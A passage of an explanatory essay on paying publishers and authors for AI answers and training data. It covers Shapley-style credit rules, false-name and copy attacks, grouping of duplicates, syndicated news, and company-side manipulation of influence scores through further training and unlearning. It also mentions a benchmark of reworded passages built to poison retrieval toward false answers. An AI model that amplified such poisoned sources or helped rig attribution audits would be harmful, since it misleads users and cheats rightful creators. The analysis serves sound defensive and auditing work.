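Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this is a general weakness of the Shapley value. Copying never lowers the copier's total in games with diminishing returns, where a page adds less as the group it joins grows, if an exact copy adds nothing to a group that has the original. MaxShapley's value formula, which adds up the best score for each key point, has the same form as one of their examples.

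The copier's total rises towards what its page would be worth alone, which is 0.6 for B. The first extra copy adds the most. In this example, a second name adds 0.10 and a third adds 0.055, and ten names would collect 0.52 in total. With very many copies, A would keep only about 0.30 and C almost nothing.

Patel and colleagues say that counting only the best page avoids over-rewarding near-duplicates. That is true of the total payment, but the copier's share of it can still be too large. They are more cautious about an optional version of their formula that rewards corroboration, in which a second source for the same fact adds value. They warn that this version can mislead when the pages are copies, syndicated versions or light rewrites of the same evidence, and that an engine may need to remove or group duplicates first.

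The example supports their warning. Suppose each extra page that supports a fact adds half as much value as the first. B's owner would then get 31 percent of the credit with one name and 57 percent with three. Under the standard formula, the same attack raises the owner's share from 28 to 45 percent. The corroboration bonus would also raise the total credit by 44 percent, so a company that paid a fixed price per unit of credit would pay that much more for no new evidence.

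### The impossibility result

A party can also gain from using false names without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson prove this with two parties, A and B, who are each worth 0 alone and worth 1 together. In search, one page might name the actress in *Kiss and Tell* and another might give her government post, and a company might value only the complete answer.

The party that arrives last completes the answer and gets the full credit of 1. Each party is last in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

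Now A's owner divides its material between two accounts, A1 and A2, so that the answer needs A1, A2 and B together. There are six orders of arrival, and each of the three is last in two of them, so each gets 1/3. A's owner collects 2/3, and B's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although A's owner has contributed nothing new.

The theorem that follows from this example covers all games with finitely many participants in which adding a participant never lowers the value. No payment rule can meet both of these conditions in every such game:

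- It pays every account exactly its Shapley value, calculated over the accounts as reported.
- No owner can ever raise its total income by replacing one account with several.

The first condition fixes every payment, so a rule that meets it must pay A's owner 1/2 before the split and 2/3 afterwards, which breaks the second condition. The two conditions conflict even if a group's value can only be 0 or 1.

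The gain can be large. If an answer needs $n$ parties and one of them splits into $k$ accounts, that party's income changes from

$$\frac1n\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{k}{n+k-1}$$

With ten needed parties, an owner with three accounts would collect 25 percent instead of 10.

The theorem does not rule out fair payment through formulas other than the Shapley value, through Shapley values calculated over real owners or groups of accounts, or in restricted kinds of games where splitting brings no gain. MaxShapley is one such case when the facts are separate. If an owner moves two key points from one page to two and the support scores don't change, its income stays the same, although MaxShapley is vulnerable to repetition.

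With the direct method, which values whole answers written from different groups of pages, repeating information can lower its owner's total share. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) considers a party that holds two interchangeable pieces of information, either of which completes what another party has. Under the Shapley value, the two pieces earn 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. If their owner withheld one, the other would earn 1/2. An owner might therefore hide a second source instead of adding a third. Real answers combine facts that several pages share with facts that are useful only together, so the most profitable attack depends on the question.

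### Formulas that give copies no extra credit

Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a page's added value over all groups of other pages, but it weights every group equally. In the example with two needed parties, an owner who splits into two accounts still earns 1/2, and one who splits into three earns only 3/8. Han and colleagues prove that copying never raises a participant's total Banzhaf value in games with diminishing returns. They also show that a participant gains little by slightly changing the copies, as long as each altered copy adds little to a group that already contains another.

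But Banzhaf values need not add up to the value of the answer, which is a problem when a company has a fixed sum to divide. Applied to pages A, B and C, the formula gives 0.525, 0.225 and 0.075. If B's owner uses three names, B's total falls to 0.169, but A falls to 0.356 and C to 0.019, so B's share of all credit rises from 27 to 31 percent. The formula deters this attack only if the company keeps the money it does not pay out. Burnat and Davidson likewise warn that rescaling Banzhaf values to fit a fixed total can turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

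Deleting each page once also gives copies no extra credit. But two pages with the same fact can both score zero, so a rival could wipe out A's income by copying A's page.

### Paying each group of copies once

Burnat and Davidson's remedy still uses the Shapley value but treats each group of matching items as one participant. The company first links items that appear to be the same, using evidence such as similar content or a shared source identifier. Items linked directly or through other items form a group. The company then reduces each group to a representative version, calculates Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's payment among the accounts in it.

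B's three copies would form one group and receive 0.25 between them, while A and C would get back their original 0.55 and 0.10.

Under this method, an owner gains nothing from false names if the attack leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged and the owner's share of each group's payment does not depend on how many accounts it has. Dividing the payment equally among accounts can break the second condition. If a group contains pages from three owners with one account each, each owner gets a third. If one of them opened two more accounts, it would get three fifths.

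The equal division in Cluster Shapley has the same weakness, although Ye and Yoganarasimhan criticize payment by relevance partly because it rewards redundant copies.

Burnat and Davidson tested their method on training data, not on search. In the main experiment, eight providers each owned 60 examples for training a classifier, and the value of a group of providers was how much its data improved the classifier's accuracy. One provider then used false names. The table shows its total payment divided by what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs, so 1.00 means no gain.

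| Attack | Shapley value per account | Groups by similarity | Groups by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data split among three names, no overlap | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping by similarity removed the 74 percent gain from copying but did nothing when an attacker split content among accounts that had none in common. Only grouping by true owner stopped that attack. The researchers knew the owners because they had created the data, whereas a real company would need evidence such as linked accounts or licence records.

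*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls such a split a shell company attack. Its remedy, as Burnat and Davidson describe it, is to calculate credit for each item and then add up each owner's credits. Moving items between accounts then leaves the owner's total unchanged. This method does not stop an owner from adding copies, so Burnat and Davidson suggest grouping the copies before adding up the credits.

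### When grouping makes the attack worse

Grouping providers can do more harm than good if it merges independent ones. Burnat and Davidson tested this by linking unrelated providers while one provider used slightly altered copies. With 5 percent of the possible false links, the attacker's payment rose from 0.96 to 1.20 times the honest amount. With 40 percent, it rose to 2.46 times, compared with 1.71 without any grouping. Missing 40 percent of the true links did much less harm; the payment was 1.13 times the honest amount.

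The three-page example shows why. Suppose the company wrongly groups A's page with B's three copies and uses A's page as the representative. The group receives 0.75. If the four pages split it equally, B's owner gets 0.56, more than the 0.405 it would get by attacking the ungrouped scheme, and A's owner gets 0.19. If the company instead counted B's copies as one piece of content, each owner would get 0.375. In the experiments, dividing the payment by distinct content cut the attacker's payment from 1.80 to 1.38 times the honest amount when 20 percent of the possible false links were present.

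Whether grouping works depends largely on how similar two items must be before the company groups them. In a test with film reviews, cutoffs from 0.78 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 means identical, removed the attacker's gain. At 0.50 and 0.95, the attacker earned about twice the honest amount, roughly the same as with no grouping. On one collection of photographs, copying brought no gain without grouping, but grouping with a loose cutoff doubled the attacker's payment.

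*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) describes a less abrupt way to weight posts. It combines groupings made at many similarity cutoffs, so a near-copy's extra influence shrinks gradually as the two texts become more alike. A payment scheme could use these weights, but they would still depend on how similar the texts are.

An attacker can also write each copy differently. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) contains sets of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. On average, two passages in a set share 32 percent of their combined vocabulary, and no pair shares more than 60 percent. A filter that grouped only texts sharing at least 80 percent of their vocabulary would count all six as separate sources. Comparing meaning might catch more of them, but with a higher risk of merging honest pages on the same topic.

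Applying these results to search is an inference. Extra training examples can change a classifier's accuracy, whereas MaxShapley scores how well each page supports an answer, so the size of the gains will differ. The danger of dividing payment equally within a wrongly merged group should carry over, because it follows from the arithmetic. Burnat and Davidson also mention that grouping items for payment does not remove them from the model's data, and this limit should apply to search too. Three copies could count once for payment and still lead the model to treat them as three sources that agree.

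### Who should be paid for a news story

News stories are hard to group even when nobody cheats. Suppose an agency reports that the Elmford bridge will close, and three newspapers publish its text under licence. A local reporter visits the bridge and writes a similar story for a fifth site. All five pages fully support the answer.

| How the company counts the pages | Agency's story, all four pages | Local reporter's site |
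|---|---|---|
| Each page separately | 80% | 20% |
| All similar pages as one group, divided equally | 80% | 20% |
| One group for each original report | 50% | 50% |

Grouping pages by similarity gives the local site no more than counting every page does, because it treats the site's independent reporting as a fifth copy. To do better, the company has to know where each story came from.

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that the texts alone cannot always show whether a source is independent or a copy. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and each source is right 70 percent of the time. One report of "yes" makes "yes" 70 percent likely. A second "yes" leaves the figure at 70 percent if it is a copy, but raises it to 84.5 percent if it is independent. The two texts could be identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the texts must be wrong by at least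 7 percentage points in one of the cases.

An experiment by Bara suggests that similarity is a poor guide in practice too. A small language model wrote reports based on memos about invented companies, and a program grouped the reports by similarity. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports presented their content differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of original sources changed fourfold. The study covers one model and one grouping program, and real news stories also contain other clues, such as bylines and agency credits.

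Stories with a common source can still add something. A newspaper that rewrites an agency report may correct a mistake or explain a detail more clearly. In Bara's simplest model, $m$ reports contain as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ measures how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. It is 0 for independent reports and 1 for exact copies. The error estimates from the experiment imply a $\rho$ of about 0.81, so 32 reports on one memo would be worth about 1.2 independent reports. On this measure, a rewrite deserves a small payment for what it adds, and a word-for-word copy deserves nothing for information.

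A newspaper that carries the agency's text still has a claim to payment, because it paid for the right to publish the story and its page may be the only version the engine can retrieve. The agency can argue that it gathered the facts and will gather fewer if others collect the money. The most workable answer is probably to pay for the story once and divide the money according to the agency's contracts with its customers. A site that copied the story without permission should get nothing, but it has no reason to admit that it copied.

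The errors AI tools make without any manipulation also hurt original reporters. The Tow Center's test found AI tools crediting syndicated and copied versions of articles. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that news received 9 percent of more than 366,000 citations, and that a few outlets received a large part of those news citations. If a company paid each group's money to its most-cited page, well-known outlets could collect it for reporting that smaller ones had done.

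A reliable record of who published first and who copied from whom would help. Burnat and Davidson mention the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, a rule that uses such a record to pay originals and derived versions separately, but they note that it does not check whether the record is true. Bara adds that people who profit from appearing independent can hide or falsify their sources. Even an honest record may not show, for example, that two reporters relied on the same council press officer.

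### Charging for names and checking owners

A company could make false names expensive. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, consider a reward $R$ divided equally among names. If one player uses $x$ names, the others use $y$, and each name costs $c$, the player earns

$$\frac{Rx}{x+y}-cx$$

With a reward of 10, a cost of 0.1 per name and three other names, a player earns 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two. Earnings peak at about 6.8 with 14 names. Adding a second name reduces earnings only if each name costs more than 1.5, which is 60 percent of the 2.5 that an honest participant receives before costs.

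Another drawback of a one-off fee is that the owner pays it once but can earn from many answers. In the example where the company pays 9 cents per answer, B's second name brings in an extra cent each time, so a $100 registration fee would pay for itself after 10,000 such answers. An honest publisher with one page that appeared in 1,000 of them would earn $25 and lose $75 by joining. A fee could therefore drive out small publishers while large attackers treated it as a business expense.

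Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also study rules that shrink the total reward as more names appear. These rules can remove the incentive to add false names without a fee, but they leave honest members with much less money. If names are free and all receive the same amount, the payment per name must at least halve whenever another name joins, or someone could profit by adding a second name. A pool that would pay $10,000 to a single member could then pay ten members no more than about $195 in total. No publisher would join on those terms, so a company that divides a pool needs some knowledge of who its members are.

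If the company knows who owns each page, it can treat all of an owner's pages as one participant. B's three copies would then earn 0.25 together, even if their wording differed completely, and B would gain nothing by splitting material between accounts. Schemes that pay only contracted members are well placed to do this because they can require company registrations and bank details before paying.

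Checks at registration can still miss an owner who sets up shell companies or pays other people to join. Accounts with a genuine history are also cheap to rent, as the Fudan team found when it paid a vendor $14 for 13 posts. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that existing identity systems are not foolproof. Stricter checks would make such attacks harder but would also exclude some honest publishers, such as bloggers who write under a pseudonym for their safety.

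## AI companies shifting payments away from authors

An AI company that pays publishers for their measured contributions has an incentive to shrink those measurements, just as publishers have an incentive to inflate them, because the company saves money whenever credit moves from a text it must pay for to one it can use for free. The best evidence that a company could do this concerns training data, the texts a model learns from before anyone asks it a question. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment at Dartmouth College in which authors lost more than half of their payments, even though an independent auditor calculated every payment according to the rules.

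### An auditor with full access

The auditor in this experiment has more access than a real auditor could expect. It receives authentic copies of the training texts, the model that produced the output, and the output itself. The company cannot edit the texts, interfere with the calculation or submit a different model, and it never sees the scores. It can only choose how to train the model further after the initial training.

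At selected points in a generated text, the auditor ranks every training example by its influence on the next character. Each of the top 1,000 examples counts for an equal share of a dollar. If 720 of them come from works whose authors are owed payment, those authors receive 72 cents. The company keeps the other 28 cents because the remaining examples come from free works. Keating and colleagues note that researchers, attribution companies and music-rights organisations have all called for payments based on influence.

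### Why a well-learned text can earn less

The direct way to measure a training text's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the output changes. That is far too expensive for a large model, so the auditor estimates the influence instead. Keating and colleagues tested two estimation methods, TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023, *TRAK*) and LoGra (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*).

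Both methods use gradients. A text's gradient shows how the model's parameters would have to change for the model to predict that text better. If a training text and an output call for similar changes, the methods infer that the text helped to produce the output. The basic formula is

$$\text{influence}=g_{\text{output}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{text}}$$

where $g_{\text{output}}$ and $g_{\text{text}}$ are the two gradients and $H$ adjusts for how sensitive the model's training error is to each change.

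The score depends on both the size and the direction of the text's gradient. When the model already predicts a text well, there is little to correct, so the gradient is small and the score tends to be low. Similarly, a student who knows a textbook by heart learns almost nothing from rereading it, so a measure based on that rereading would give the textbook little credit.

TRAK multiplies each training example's score by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for that example. Suppose an author's text and a free text both start with a $p$ of 0.6 and equal scores. The company trains the model further on the author's text, which raises that text's $p$ to 0.9 and cuts its multiplier from 0.4 to 0.1. The company also makes the model unlearn the free text by training it to predict that text worse, which lowers the free text's $p$ to 0.2 and raises its multiplier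 to 0.8. If the rest of the formula doesn't change, the free text now scores eight times as high as the author's.

Choe and colleagues, who designed LoGra, had already seen part of this problem. They found that the basic formula often rated unusual texts with large gradients as the most valuable. They reduced the effect by adjusting each text's score for its influence on itself, but still listed the problem as a limitation. They also declined to say how scores should translate into money, because society has no agreed norm for that.

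### The experiment with 20 books

Keating and colleagues trained a model with about 11 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 20 popular out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They treated five books as free and the other 15 as if their authors were owed payment, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model then continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book, and the auditor measured influence at five points in each continuation.

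The table shows averages. Accuracy is how often the model correctly predicted the next character in passages from the paid works that were not in its training data. For the style test, GPT-4o guessed which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like.

| Further training | Accuracy on paid works | Style test | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
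| Learning the paid works | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Learning the paid works, weak unlearning of free works | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Learning the paid works, stronger unlearning of free works | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

The strongest version cut the authors' share by 62.5 percent under TRAK and by 16.7 percent under LoGra. One author lost 89 percent under TRAK. The results fit the gradient-based explanation, but Keating and colleagues present it as a theory and do not report how the gradients changed.

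Most of the saving under TRAK came from unlearning, the step a company would find hardest to justify. Any company might train its model further on valuable books, but it has less reason to make the model worse at texts it can use for free. Keating and colleagues argue that unlearning has an ordinary technical justification because it shifts the model towards the more valuable works.

Their best-known example needs particular caution. They trained a model on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then trained it further on *Star Wars* and made it unlearn *Romeo and Juliet*. For a passage about Luke and the Death Star, George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from 45 cents on the dollar to 10. But 45 cents was already low for a passage that plainly resembles *Star Wars*. Even before the manipulation, TRAK must have credited Shakespeare with the other 55 cents.

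### What the company loses

Keating and colleagues say an attack counts only if the company keeps the value of the authors' work, because the company could otherwise cut payments to zero by not using the books. They argue that their attacks meet this condition because results on the style test improved every time.

However, in the strongest version, accuracy on the paid works fell by 29 percent, from 68.1 to 48.4 percent. If each character were an independent guess, the chance of getting five in a row right would fall from about 15 to 3 percent. Under LoGra, moving from weak to stronger unlearning saved the company one more cent but lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

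A model's score on the style test could improve while its writing got worse. Keating and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, memorizing the training passages and becoming worse at predicting new ones. Text that repeats the names and stock phrases of *Dracula* is easy to recognize but may be poorly written. The experiment therefore shows that payments can fall while an author's style stays recognizable, but not that a company could make the largest cuts and still have an equally useful model.

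There are no error bars, and nobody has yet published a test on a large language model. Keating and colleagues plan to use models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

An earlier study kept accuracy much higher but assumed the company knew more. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained simple image classifiers to raise the influence score of one chosen training image. In 64 to 88 percent of attempts, the image ranked first while accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points. A company could use this method to favour a business partner. Just giving the chosen image more weight in training never put it first, which is consistent with the idea that learning an example better does not raise its score.

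In the Dartmouth experiment, the company gains from moving credit to free works only because it keeps their share of the dollar. If the contract instead divided the whole dollar among the 15 paid works, moving credit to free works would save the company nothing. Individual authors could still lose money, because the manipulation did not affect them all equally and the company might prefer some to others.

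### What a search company controls

These percentages do not apply to AI search, where credit goes to pages the engine retrieved for one answer. MaxShapley, for example, uses no training gradients. But a search company that pays by use has a similar motive and makes more of the relevant decisions itself. There seems to be no published evidence that any company exploits those decisions in the ways described below, which are inferred from what such a company controls.

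The AI company decides which pages its model reads, and it often has many to choose from. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026), a working paper led by Microsoft Research, analysed answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States. It split news articles into single facts and comments, and matched these across 1,375 publishers. Each item cited in an answer appeared at 22.4 publishers on average, though 27.2 percent of the cited items appeared at only one. The average would be lower for subjects with less news coverage.

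Suppose 20 pages state a fact equally well, ten of them belong to paid members, and a reranker picks four for the model to read. If it picked at random, two would be members' pages on average, and at 1 cent each, the AI company would pay 2 cents per answer. If the reranker favored free pages enough to lower the average from two members' pages to one, the company would save $1 million over 100 million answers, and readers might not notice.

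Choosing the cheaper of two equally good sources is not necessarily dishonest, since businesses do the same with other supplies. It becomes a problem if the company has promised publishers that payment will not affect selection, or if readers get worse answers. A company that favored cheap sources too heavily would also lose users and members.

Under payment by citation, the company could instruct the model to cite fewer pages, or to cite a free page over a member's page when both support a statement. Under payment by support, the company chooses the scoring model and the instructions. Patel and colleagues ran MaxShapley with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with GPT-4.1 nano, and found that Haiku identified relevant pages noticeably better. A company could try several defensible scoring models and keep the one that produced the lowest bill. This would save money if it paid a fixed price per unit of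 credit, but not if it divided a fixed sum among members.

Payment by causal influence creates an incentive closer to the one in the Dartmouth experiment. A model that learned a fact in training may not need the page that states it, as with the Elmford archive. A company could train its model on a publisher's pages and later find that retrieving them made little difference. The publisher's work would still be the source of the knowledge, but a scheme based only on retrieved pages would pay little for it. Payment for recent news would be safer, since the model could not have learned it in advance.

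### A shared index of who reported what

To remedy biased selection, Mobius and colleagues propose an index that lists every publisher that reported a fact and when each did so. A publisher can then earn a share even if the engine did not retrieve its page for that answer. This matters because most of the overlap between publishers is not visible from the retrieved pages alone, which made 86.2 percent of the cited items seem to have a single publisher.

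With such an index, a member would keep its share even if an AI company replaced its page with a free page that reports the same fact. Publishers could also inspect their entries and challenge errors. A rule that pays whoever reported a fact first would depend on accurate publication times, but only 33.3 percent of pages from established news organizations had an exact time, compared with 58.4 percent of other pages.

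The company would still choose which publishers to include in the index and which facts to use in an answer. The contract would also have to specify who receives the shares of publishers outside the scheme. If 5 members and 15 non-members reported a fact and the company kept the non-members' shares, the members would split only a quarter of the payment. The company would then save money by adding more non-members to the index.

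### What outside checks can and cannot find

If the company calculates influence scores itself, it can cheat more simply by lowering them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) points out that a company paying a fixed price per unit of influence could halve its payments by halving every score. An auditor could test how well the scores predict the model's behaviour, but might not know whether better scores were possible.

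They prove that an auditor can retrain the model on samples of the data to check whether scores are close to the best possible ones. The number of retrainings depends on the precision required, not on how many texts the company used, but few auditors could afford to retrain a leading model several times. The proof also assumes that both sides agree on the training data and procedure.

A correct calculation alone doesn't stop the attacks in *FU-AUTHOR*, because the company changes the model before the auditor measures it. An auditor would need the training records to see that someone had made the model unlearn free texts. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that the company trained the model honestly. These proofs could confirm which steps the company took, but the contract would have to specify which steps are allowed.

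Yadav and colleagues also suggest checking whether small changes to the parameters would still reduce the model's training error, since the influence formula assumes that they would not. Such changes should reduce the error after deliberate unlearning, but they might also do so after ordinary further training, so this check could produce many false alarms on commercial models.

For search, Strauss and colleagues propose that companies publish a standard record of each answer's search queries, retrieved pages, relevance scores, reranking and citations. Existing software can already record these steps. If members supplied half of the retrieved pages but only a fifth of those passed to the model, an auditor would have reason to investigate. The gap could still reflect differences in page quality, and the relevance scores come from the company's own model.

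An auditor with access to the reranker could run a better test by submitting the same text once under a member's name and once under a non-member's. A lower ranking for the member's copy would reveal a direct penalty for membership. The test would miss a reranker that favoured features common on free sites, such as a particular layout, because both copies would have the same features.

Records can also be incomplete, and Strauss and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's were. Publishers could compare the records with their own server logs, but those logs don't show when an engine reads a stored copy of a page instead of visiting the site. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) proposes that engines commit to a published ratio of pages crawled to visits sent back. Publishers could check much of that ratio themselves, but it measures only traffic, so it wouldn't show whether payments are correct.

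Without access to the engine, outsiders can only ask questions and count citations. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) finds that generative search engines have low internal consistency, so these counts are noisy. An auditor would need about 1,600 independent questions for members, and as many for a comparison group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in members' citation rate from 50 to 45 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The auditor would also have to show that the two groups' pages were equally good.
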